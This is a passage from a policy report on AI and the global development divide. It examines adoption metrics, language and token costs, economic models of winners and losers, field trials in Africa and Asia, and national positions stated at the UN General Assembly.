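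People without digital records may be shut out of credit, insurance and contracts as well as missing from statistics. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, suggest that as AI systems take over decisions in these areas, they will favour people whose identity and transactions they can verify. A street trader who deals in cash would then lose access even if AI took none of their work. Whether or not this hypothesis is right, planners who rely on usage data would overlook the same trader.

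### How Microsoft counts users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how Microsoft calculates its figures. The company starts with Windows users who share diagnostic data and spend at least 90 minutes a month on their devices. It calculates the share who visit sites such as ChatGPT or Gemini, multiplies this by a factor for computer and tablet ownership, and adds an estimate for phones based on the country's general web traffic.

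Suppose that 30 per cent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, the ownership factor is 0.15, and phones carry one and a half times as much web traffic as computers:

- Computers: 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 per cent
- Phones: 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 per cent
- People who use both: 0.045 × 0.0675 = 0.3 per cent
- Total: 4.5 + 6.75 − 0.3 = about 10.9 per cent

More than half of the total comes from phone use, which Microsoft did not observe. The method assumes that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the rest of the web. Misra and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.1 for the ownership factor to avoid unrealistically low figures for the poorest countries.

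The figures are more hopeful when they count only people with internet access. About 12 per cent of working-age Zambians used AI in the first half of 2025, but 34 per cent of those online did. In 15 countries with very low internet access, 23 per cent of connected people used AI, compared with 20 per cent in other countries. Misra and colleagues see this as evidence of demand that poor infrastructure holds back. They may be right, but connected people are as unrepresentative here as in online polls, and the minimum ownership factor may inflate the result.

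Companies also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Microsoft reports that it grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. But people in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that period and 1.79 times as likely at the end, so the ratio barely changed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the gap is closing, because messages per person grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere. But a country that goes from 1 message per person to 1.5 has grown faster than one that goes from 10 to 12, even though the difference between them has widened. A plan to narrow the gap should specify how it measures the gap.

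### Why the rankings disagree

In hypothetical country A, 30 per cent of people use a chatbot and send 50 messages a month each. In country B, 20 per cent use it and send 100 each. A has more users per head, but B has more messages per head, at 20 a month compared with 15. If 10 per cent of A's users and 2 per cent of B's pay for a subscription, A has 7.5 times as many subscribers per head.

India's rank varies widely depending on the measure. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* lists India and the United States as leaders in total users, and India is among the top five countries for total use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. But it ranks 63rd on Microsoft's list, and Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that Indians used Claude only about a quarter as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest. South Korea ranked 18th by share of users in late 2025 but second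 in paid ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Rankings by paid use partly measure who can afford a subscription. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) covers business customers. Kemp's *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (2026) uses a survey of more than 240,000 internet users in 54 large economies.

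| What the measure counts | Countries near the top | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people who use generative AI | UAE, Singapore, Norway | How much they use it, and for what |
| Total ChatGPT users | United States, India | The size of the population |
| Paying ChatGPT subscribers | United States, South Korea | People on free accounts |
| Businesses that buy ChatGPT | United States, UK, Germany | Staff who use personal accounts at work |
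| Use of Claude relative to working-age population | Singapore, Canada | Rival products |
| Internet users who used any AI tool in the past month | Kenya, UAE, Indonesia | Everyone offline |

OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person in a sample from individual accounts. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out accounts that employers manage, so a country where companies pay for AI will look less active than it is. Each developer's data also exclude use of competitors' products. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with open weights, is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, and none of that use appears in figures from OpenAI or Anthropic.

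National averages don't show which people use AI within a country. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, analysed samples of about a million Claude conversations, which Anthropic's software had matched to occupational tasks. Their index is zero when use is in proportion to employment in each occupation and close to 1 when almost all of it is in the best-paid occupations. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98, although professionals make up less than 5 per cent of Tanzania's workers. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because Claude has attracted an unusually large number of programmers and the software classifies the task rather than the person. A Tanzanian shopkeeper who asked for help with a website would count as a computer professional. Still, a rise in Tanzania's average AI use could easily come from a few thousand office workers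 in Dar es Salaam.

### Languages and their cost

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them now have the social, digital and data foundations to be included meaningfully in AI systems. MMMLU, one of the main multilingual tests, covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Hausa or Amharic. Most of the others are major languages such as Spanish and Chinese, so a good average score may hide a poor result in Yoruba.

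How well AI works in a language seems to affect how many people use it. On a Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 37.1 per cent over roughly the period when GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached the public. Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoons, and acknowledges that Korean is not short of digital text. The effect may be weaker for languages that developers have less material to train on. Fan and Nguyen found that AI use was more likely to spread beyond well-paid professions in countries where English is an official language.

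Language also affects the price. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Software called a tokenizer learns these pieces from a sample of text, so common English words get a token each while words in a rare script break into fragments. "The child has a fever" is typically five tokens. In Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, the sentence is ልጁ ትኩሳት አለው, which has nine letters and two spaces. Computers store each of those letters as three bytes, for a total of 29 bytes with the spaces. If the tokenizer has learned nothing about Amharic, it may need a token for every byte:

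- English: 5 tokens
- Amharic, one token per letter or space: 11 tokens, or 2.2 times as many
- Amharic, one token per byte: 29 tokens, or 5.8 times as many

Suppose a health service handles a million exchanges a month, each of which would take 500 tokens in English, and the model costs $2 per million tokens. The monthly bill would be $1,000 in English, $2,200 in the better Amharic case and $5,800 in the worse one. The Amharic version would also take longer to generate and reach the model's limit on text length sooner. Newer tokenizers handle many languages more efficiently, so a ministry should count the tokens in its own documents with the model it plans to buy.

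### What poorer countries supply

A description of only what poorer countries lack would leave out their part in making AI, which is the basis of the moral claim from contribution. Workers in Africa and elsewhere label images and rate chatbot answers to train models. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, cites press reports of pay below $2 an hour for Kenyans who worked on ChatGPT, and just over a dollar an hour for some African workers. Muğurtay notes that these workers pay the same price as everyone else for advanced AI tools. At $2 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription costs ten hours' pay. OpenAI has since added a cheaper plan, and DeepSeek's chatbot is free, but neither changes what the labellers earn. Because the work is often part-time and insecure, hourly rates also overstate their income.

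Data are harder to measure. People in poorer countries supply text, photographs and conversations, but developers rarely publish how much of their training material comes from each country. Even a complete count would not show how much a given text improved the model.

Good figures exist for the volume of minerals mined. The US Geological Survey estimates that the Democratic Republic of Congo mined about 220,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2024, roughly three quarters of the world total. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronic devices, so this tonnage greatly overstates the country's contribution to AI. A fair estimate would trace the metal through refineries, many of them in China, to the equipment in data centres. The Scientific Panel describes the geopolitics of critical mineral supply chains as underexamined.

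### Access and influence

Widespread use of AI evidently gives a country little control over the technology. The UAE ranks first on Microsoft's list of countries by share of people who use AI, at 70.1 per cent, but it depends on American companies for its most advanced chips. The United States ranks only 21st and China is far lower, at 16.4 per cent, yet these two countries dominate both compute and model development.

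The Scientific Panel also sees the AI divide as a matter of both influence and access. It lists three kinds of capacity: infrastructure, talent, and the ability of governments to understand and regulate AI. Each depends on the others, since engineers tend to leave a country that lacks the machines they need, and a regulator without engineers cannot check what a company tells it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

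A planner can assess capacity by asking what a country could do if a foreign developer withdrew its model or changed its safeguards. A country that only has access to the model would have to accept the change or find another supplier. A country with engineers and some compute could switch to an open-weight model and adapt it. If its government could also test models, it could show other governments that the change had made the model worse in Swahili, for example, and perhaps get the developer to reverse the change.

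### A profile of Kenya

Kenya shows how much a country's starting position depends on the measure used. The electricity and internet figures below are approximate, and estimates of internet use vary widely.

| Measure | Kenya | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use generative AI, early 2026 | 8.7% | Global South 15.4% |
| Internet users who used any AI tool in the past month | 97.5% | United States 71.5% |
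| Internet users who used ChatGPT in the past month, mid-2025 | 42.1% | Japan 5.8% |
| People with electricity | About three quarters | Global South 88.9% |
| People online | Between a third and a half | Global South 65.7% |
| Compute | Part of the 10% outside the United States and China | United States 75% |
| Languages in the 14-language test | Swahili, but not Kikuyu or Luo | English has its own version |

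Kenya leads the world on one measure but is well below the average for developing countries on another. The 97.5 per cent figure excludes people who are offline. Kemp explains that it includes the use of AI features in ordinary software such as Microsoft Office, so someone who uses a design program with an AI button may count.

The different definitions do not explain the whole gap. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (2025) reports that 42.1 per cent of Kenyan internet users used ChatGPT, while Microsoft estimated that only 7.8 per cent of working-age Kenyans used any generative AI in the first half of 2025. Both figures can be right only if fewer than one in five Kenyans were online, which is well below the usual estimates. The survey probably reached unusually keen internet users, and Microsoft's method may miss people who use AI only on their phones. If between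 a third and a half of Kenyans were online and the survey was accurate, between 14 and 21 per cent used ChatGPT. A planner could reasonably work with a range of 8 to 21 per cent for that period.

Kenya has more influence than you would expect from its compute. It is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes and was among the first states to back the Finnish and Norwegian call. The government has finished consulting the public on a draft AI policy, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* (2026). None of this shows whether it has the staff to test a frontier model in Swahili, which would be a better measure of its capacity than the number of Kenyans who use one.

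In The Standard's *Tech envoy Kenya taking the lead in adoption of digital tools* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, cites the country's high ranking for AI use as a reason to build more data centres. But the ranking describes Kenyans who are already online. Without cheaper connections and more reliable power, a data centre would do little for Kenyans who are offline. It could give Kenyan engineers a place to adapt and test models if its owner reserved some of the machines for them.

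## Estimating who gains and who loses

A country's chips, power lines and user numbers show how well placed it is to use AI, but not whether AI will make it richer. Much of the effect on a poor country depends on what happens elsewhere. If a factory in Ohio starts sewing shirts with robots, garment workers in Dhaka may lose work even if nobody in Bangladesh has automated anything.

Most economists who have studied the question expect rich countries to gain more from AI than poor ones, but they disagree about whether poor countries will gain less or become poorer. The two outcomes call for different plans, because a country that gains too little needs help adopting AI, while one that loses its export income needs a new source of income, which adopting AI may not provide.

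### How a richer world can leave a country poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how a country could lose. Better technology lets the world produce more from the same resources, so in principle everyone could gain. But markets do not share the gains evenly, and some people may end up with less than before. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but nobody has the authority to do this between countries.

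Their basic model divides the world into advanced economies, which own the capital, and a developing country, which has only workers. Capital here covers skills as well as machines. The developing country makes simple goods such as textiles and sells them abroad to pay for what it consumes. World output (Y) depends on capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

The exponent α is the share of world income that goes to the owners of capital. Labour-saving AI raises α, because machines take over tasks that workers used to do. Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5:

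- Output per worker rises from 2^0.4 = 1.32 to 2^0.5 = 1.41, or by 7 per cent.
- The wage falls from 0.6 × 1.32 = 0.79 to 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71, or by 11 per cent.

The world as a whole is richer, but the developing country, whose income comes from wages, is 11 per cent poorer. Its terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, have worsened, so the same shipment of shirts buys less food.

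AI reduces workers' share of output but also increases total output, so wages can rise if capital is abundant enough. With eight units of capital per worker, the same change would raise wages by about 3 per cent. The units are arbitrary, so nobody can compare this figure with the world's actual capital per worker to tell whether wages would rise or fall.

A country can also protect itself by owning capital. In the example with two units per worker, it would break even if it owned about 47 per cent of the world average capital per head. Capital counts towards this share only if the country owns it, wherever it is located. The profits of a foreign-owned data centre in Nairobi, for example, are foreign income, apart from whatever Kenya can tax.

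Countries that export raw materials face a similar risk, since AI may help producers use less oil or metal. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the effect to vary widely, with oil exporters likely to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

In the long run workers do better, because higher returns encourage investment. If investment continues until the return on capital falls back to its old level, capital per worker in the example rises from 2 to about 3.6, and wages end up 20 per cent higher than before AI. But this result assumes that production needs only capital and labour. If it also needs land or minerals, which investors cannot make more of, the owners of those resources may take the gains instead. Skilled workers may also gain at the expense of unskilled ones. People who live close to subsistence cannot wait decades for investment to catch up.

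Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that AI markets will be competitive. A model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so a few firms can serve the whole world and charge well above cost. The countries that host them may become "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits. Korinek and Stiglitz find no evidence that developing countries would replace the income they lose by selling data, as some people hope.

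### What happens to an outsourced job

A single job can illustrate the low-wage advantage. Suppose an American retailer pays for staff in Manila to answer customers' emails. Each employee costs $700 a month, including the office and supervision, and answers 1,400 emails a month, so each email costs $0.50. It would cost $3 in the United States.

Suppose an AI agent uses 30,000 tokens per email at $3 per million tokens, or $0.09 per email. Expensive mistakes add an average of $0.10 per email. The agent passes the hardest emails to a person, who needs twice the usual time for them. A planner should replace these assumed figures with real quotations.

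| Who answers | Staff in Manila | Staff in the United States | Saving from using Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $0.50 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| AI, with 10% of emails passed to people | $0.29 | $0.79 | $0.50 |
| AI, with 2% passed to people | $0.21 | $0.31 | $0.10 |

In the second row, the retailer still has a good reason to hire in Manila, but it needs only a fifth of the working hours. In the third row, hiring there saves it ten cents, and it might prefer to keep the work at home. The same low wages save the employer less as the work takes fewer human hours.

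If the Manila office handled 100 million emails a year, its income would fall from $50 million to $10 million and then to $2 million. Companies might offer more service if it were cheaper, but the number of emails would have to grow fivefold to save all the jobs in the second case. The result does not depend much on the price of AI. The agent would be cheaper than people at any price below $10 per million tokens if 10 per cent of emails were passed to Manila. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the price of using some frontier models has already fallen by over 99 per cent.

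The best evidence so far from real call centres is more encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved by about 30 per cent. Although the assistant only suggested replies, a 15 per cent gain would mean that a company with a fixed number of customers needed 13 per cent fewer agents.

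### Taxes, debt and migration

When an outsourcing office shrinks, the government loses tax revenue as well. Barhoumi and colleagues describe a workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in December 2025, where about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed the effects of AI that can do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. Participants expected revenue from taxes on labour to shrink while the need for social spending grew. Rich countries can move towards taxing capital, but this may be harder for poor countries because the capital and the companies that own it may be abroad.

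Participants also expected manufacturing to return to rich countries as robots became cheaper, and money to leave countries without reliable power or clear rules. Migration from poorer to richer countries would probably decline, because rich countries would need fewer workers. Nepal, for example, depends heavily on money that migrants send home, so this decline could matter more there than AI's effect on jobs in Kathmandu.

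Debt could become a problem before any of this happens, because interest rates may rise as soon as investors expect AI to bring rapid growth. A government with debts of 60 per cent of GDP would eventually pay 0.6 per cent of GDP more each year for every extra percentage point of interest. Barhoumi and colleagues see little sign so far that markets expect growth that fast. But the countries least able to afford such a rise are the poorest ones, which World Bank economists describe in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) as already burdened by debt and years of weak investment.

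### Cheaper expertise

The best argument for optimism is that poor countries have too few experts, so even an imperfect AI adviser may be better than no adviser. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work by text message or voice call on basic phones.

In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. It estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. These figures cover only the direct effects of generative AI on jobs where they are now, so they would not count a garment worker in Dhaka who loses work because a factory in Ohio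 uses robots to make the same clothes.

Easier access to expertise also helps customers more reliably than it helps workers. Satellite navigation made taxi driving easier to learn, which let more people do it but held down drivers' pay. A nurse who can diagnose malaria with AI may likewise do more for patients without earning more.

### What the field trials found

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Some, chosen at random, got an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got an ordinary business guide. On average the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profits. Owners who were already successful did 15 to 20 per cent better with it, depending on the version of the paper, but struggling owners did 8 to 10 per cent worse. Successful and struggling owners both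 asked for plenty of advice, but the struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems.

Nigerian secondary pupils gained more in a trial reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025). In a six-week after-school programme, they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Including questions on digital skills and AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations. The World Bank team equates this to between one and a half and two years of normal schooling, which partly reflects how little pupils learn in a normal year. Since the comparison group had no after-school lessons, the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra time with a teacher. Girls and pupils who were already doing well gained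 most.

A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those without it. The study, which OpenAI helped to run, found no clear difference in how many patients later felt better.

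*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (2026), an IMF working paper, distinguishes AI that mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, which may reinforce existing gaps, from AI that makes learning easier in weaker economies, which could narrow them. These results fit that distinction, since the Kenyan business adviser mainly helped capable firms, while the Philippine call-centre assistant helped novices learn. The type of task may explain the difference. A call centre can check whether an answer solved the problem, and novices can copy what the best agents do, but nobody can know in advance whether a struggling shopkeeper should change suppliers.

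If AI raised productivity by 15 per cent, as in the Philippine call centres, across 16.2 per cent of jobs, and those jobs paid average wages, the economy's total output would rise by roughly 2.4 per cent. If only half of those workers used it, the gain would be 1.2 per cent. The real effect could be even smaller, because a tailor who gets good advice may just take customers from the tailor next door. It could also be larger, because all these studies used models that are now well out of date.

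### The IMF's model of the world economy

Trials like these cannot show what happens to trade, investment or exchange rates. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate these effects with a model of the whole world economy. They start with earlier estimates of the gain in productivity that AI might bring to the United Kingdom over ten years, and scale them for each region:

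regional gain = UK gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations where AI can do an above-average part of the work. Access equals 1 where a country can use AI freely.

The low-income group scores 0.35 for preparedness, compared with 0.77 for the United States. In local services such as shops, schools and clinics, its exposure is 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the United States. Its productivity gain in these services is therefore (0.35 ÷ 0.77) × (0.47 ÷ 0.67) = 32 per cent of the American gain. In farming, mining and most manufacturing, it is 18 per cent. The finding that poor countries gain less therefore comes largely from a reasonable assumption that Cerutti and colleagues put into the model.

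The two scenarios used by Cerutti and colleagues reflect a dispute about how much work AI will change. Daron Acemoglu estimates that US companies could profitably automate 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate about 30 per cent. Acemoglu therefore expects productivity to rise by about 0.7 per cent over the decade, while Aghion and Bunel expect 6.8 per cent. Cerutti and colleagues start from British gains of 1.3 and 3.4 per cent and scale them to 1.5 and 4.3 per cent for the United States. Both scaled figures fall between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel. Investment then adds to the effect on GDP.

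| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

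The "low-income" group contains only eight countries, among them Bangladesh and Nigeria. Malawi and most other very poor countries are in the last row.

In the high scenario, the average American, with an income of about $87,000, would gain $4,700 a year by the end of the decade, and the average Nigerian, with about $1,200, would gain $32. Yet the ratio between the two incomes would grow by less than 3 per cent, which Nigeria could offset by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year. On these figures, ordinary decisions about power stations or exchange rates could easily affect the gap more than AI does.

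If export controls halved access to AI in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China, GDP in those countries would be about one percentage point lower than in the high scenario. Raising each country's preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in its group would close only part of the gap with rich countries.

The model leaves out most of what Korinek and Stiglitz worry about. It has no unemployment and no foreign ownership, so no country sends profits abroad to the owners of AI companies. Its effect on prices is also quite different from the one they fear. In the model, AI makes American services such as health care and education cheaper, so the dollar falls against poorer countries' currencies. That makes American goods cheaper for Nigerians but Nigerian goods harder to sell. Exports make up about a third of GDP in the low-income group. If those exports bought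 11 per cent less, as in the example with robots and shirts, the loss would be about 3.5 per cent of GDP, more than the gain in the high scenario.

Other forecasts rely on some of the same inputs. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 56 economies, but it uses the same preparedness index and measures each industry's exposure to AI with American data. A bank clerk in Lagos may do quite different work from one in Chicago. If the index is a poor guide to which countries will use AI well, both studies will be wrong in the same direction.

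UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could also widen gaps in people's capabilities and in the quality of government. The report behind it, *The Next Great Divergence*, is named after the period when industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. UNDP treats a repeat as a risk that policy can prevent. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, introduces the findings with a caution about technology forecasts, noting that Thomas Edison was confident films would end reading.

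### Where two famous numbers come from

AI could add 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). Politicians and journalists often repeat the 4 per cent figure, which comes from *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines estimates of each country's exposure to AI with scenarios of how quickly the country adopts it.

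*Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (IPS, 2026), written by IMF economists, puts the gain at about 0.2 per cent at current levels of preparedness. The lead author told Reuters that this was "a rounding error". Serrari Group's *IMF Says AI Could Add 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa GDP* gives 0.2 per cent as the gain in productivity and 0.4 per cent as the gain in GDP. Either way, at least nine tenths of the headline 4 per cent gain depends on improvements that have not happened yet. For the average Nigerian, 4 per cent is $48 a year and 0.2 per cent is $2.40. Better power and internet would also raise incomes without AI, so anyone who uses the 4 per cent figure to justify spending on AI should check whether the money would be better spent on the grid.

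By September, a Reuters story in Dunya News had reduced this to a gain of about 4 per cent "under the right conditions", omitting the lower figure. It also repeated the World Bank's claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade.

That claim is a headline in the *World Development Report 2026*, but neither the report's main messages nor the announcement gives a calculation to support it. If it referred to income, it would be far too optimistic. A country whose income per head grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about seven times richer in a century. To do that in ten years, it would have to grow by 22 per cent a year, a rate no large country has ever come close to sustaining for that long.

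The World Bank supports the claim by arguing that AI expands access to expertise and spreads unusually fast. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. But the comparison switches from lower-income to middle-income countries, and visiting a website is much easier than bringing electricity to a village. The claim is more plausible for particular services. A country that would need a century to train enough radiologists might have software reading most of its X-rays within ten years, if its clinics had X-ray machines.

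Forecasts that use different definitions and dates are hard to compare. The African Development Bank expects AI to add $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, nearly a third of its current output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). The World Trade Organization expects a gain of 12 to 13 per cent in world GDP by 2040, with the greatest disruption for service workers in developing countries (Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*). A plan that relies on one of these forecasts should state the forecast's date, its conditions and the expected result if those conditions aren't met.

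### If AI can replace most labour

Almost all these estimates concern AI that changes some of the tasks in some jobs. The exposure index in the IMF's model dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Several of the model's assumptions would not hold under advanced AI.

AI can raise workers' pay when it assists them, but once it can do the whole job, its cost limits what anyone will pay a person to do it. If an agent can do a day's bookkeeping for $2 of computing, no company has a reason to pay even a well-trained bookkeeper in Accra more than $2 a day. The usual advice to invest in skills would then be much less useful, at least for office work.

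The winners might also change if machines could fully replace workers. In the version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model that assumes this, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has cobalt, might then do better than Bangladesh, which has many workers and few minerals, even though Bangladesh scores higher on most measures of preparedness. Ordinary Congolese would benefit only if they received a share of the mines' profits.

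Low exposure to AI would not protect a country from losing out. In the IMF's model, a country of farmers gains little from AI but also has little to lose. But if robots become cheap, its future factories may never open, leaving young people without the jobs that factories created in other countries as they developed. This is a particular problem in Africa, where the working-age population is growing fast. In China it is shrinking, so machines can replace many workers who would be retiring anyway.

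Advanced AI might end the pattern, cited by optimists, of people always finding new work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. People moved into those jobs because machines could not do them as cheaply, but advanced AI might be able to.

A better reason to expect slower change is that much work needs a human body. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research that divides the economy into "intelligence" work, which people can do remotely, and physical work. As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical work, so wages may rise at first and later fall as too many workers compete for the same jobs. Growth may also level off, because software cannot do physical tasks such as pouring concrete. Most people in poor countries already do physical work, so they might notice little change until robots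 are cheap and reliable.

Participants at the IMF workshop expected poorer countries to grow, but less than rich ones. But Cerutti and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alonso and others in which robots that replace unskilled workers can reduce GDP in developing countries. The disagreement is mainly about how easily machines can replace unskilled workers and who owns the machines, and evidence from today's chatbots cannot settle either question. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that even a 10 per cent chance of losses on this scale would justify preparing for them, and they think the chance is higher than that.

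### The invisibility hypothesis

In the worst case, poor people would lose their place in the world economy altogether. Lechuga López and Lara call their version of this scenario the invisibility hypothesis, because it begins with AI systems refusing credit, insurance and contracts to people without digital records.

Such exclusion could reinforce itself, because a street trader who cannot get a loan sells less and produces fewer records, which weakens the next application. Lechuga López and Lara contrast this with colonial rule, which exploited people because it needed their labour. In the most extreme future they describe, the owners of AI need only land and minerals from poor countries, and can extract the minerals with hardly any local workers. They think a milder outcome is more likely, in which educated and well-connected people in Lagos or Lima do well and everyone else slowly loses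 ground.

The hypothesis comes without original data or a test, and it has some weaknesses. Many street traders have never had a bank loan or an insurance policy, so they cannot lose one. The hypothesis holds only if AI leaves them worse off than they are now, for example because wholesalers stop dealing with anyone who pays in cash.

Technology can also make people more visible. In Kenya, the mobile payment service M-Pesa brought transfers, savings and loans to people far from any bank branch. AI could extend this, since a system that can read a photograph of a trader's handwritten ledger needs less standardised paperwork than a bank clerk does. But the same records would make the trader easier to tax or monitor.

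An economic objection to the more extreme version is that people can still trade with one another. If the rest of the world stopped buying from Malawi, Malawian farmers would still need roofs and builders would still need maize. The country would lose the benefits of foreign trade, including imported medicines and fuel, but not its whole economy. Local trade would not protect people if foreign owners of AI could outbid them for land, energy and food, so control of land may matter more to the poorest people than access to a chatbot.

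Politics could help or harm citizens. Governments usually need their citizens' taxes and labour, which gives even poor citizens some influence. A government that relied on payments from mines and data centres would need its citizens less, as the history of some oil states suggests.

A regulator could test the milder version of the hypothesis now by comparing a lender's approval rates for traders with and without formal records, before and after the lender starts using AI. To find out whether the rejected traders would have repaid, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of them anyway.

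## Setting priorities between catastrophic risk, present harm and development

A regulator in a poor country who wanted to run that test on lenders might have only two or three colleagues who understand AI, and other agencies would want their time too. The health ministry needs someone to check a diagnostic tool, the central bank is worried about hackers, and the foreign ministry has to send somebody to New York in May. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders mentioned AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Acting on AI, unlike mentioning it in a speech, takes officials away from other work.

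A country's priorities should depend on its circumstances. Poverty makes the same loss more damaging, since a family without savings cannot absorb the theft of a month's wages, and it forces every AI project to compete with vaccines and roads for funding. Weak institutions limit which remedies will work. A right to appeal against an automated decision helps little if the courts take years to hear the case. Politics determines whom the government tries to protect, and a president who expects to lose the next election may see opposition newspapers as the main digital threat.

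### What governments asked for

The speeches in September's General Debate partly reflected what each country could sell or stood to lose. The Democratic Republic of Congo brought up cobalt, and its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". South Africa also mines critical minerals, and EFE's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026) reports that it asked for Africa to have a role in managing them and in writing the rules for AI.

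*India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (IANS, 2026) reports that Malaysia's foreign minister, whose country has attracted many data centres, objected to countries supplying the water, energy and land while most of the profit goes elsewhere. India's foreign minister defended every nation's right to develop its own models and said that AI, once a source of hope, had become a source of anxiety (*Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, IANS, 2026).

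Small states cannot rely on size or minerals. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. allAfrica reports that Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed in November that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took nearly the opposite view. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying that state control of AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He offered companies tax incentives and limited liability. Depending on how Argentina writes the liability law, victims of a faulty agent could bear more of the loss.

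South Africa's government alone put forward several priorities within three days. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) reports that the country's UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, cited technology companies' own warnings about uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour". The foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, then gave a speech centred on inequality, debt and climate finance, pointing out that the poorest half of the world owns 2 per cent of its wealth (SAnews, *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy*, 2026). These concerns are compatible, but speeches do not show which one the government would fund first, so a planner should check its budget.

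### Development first

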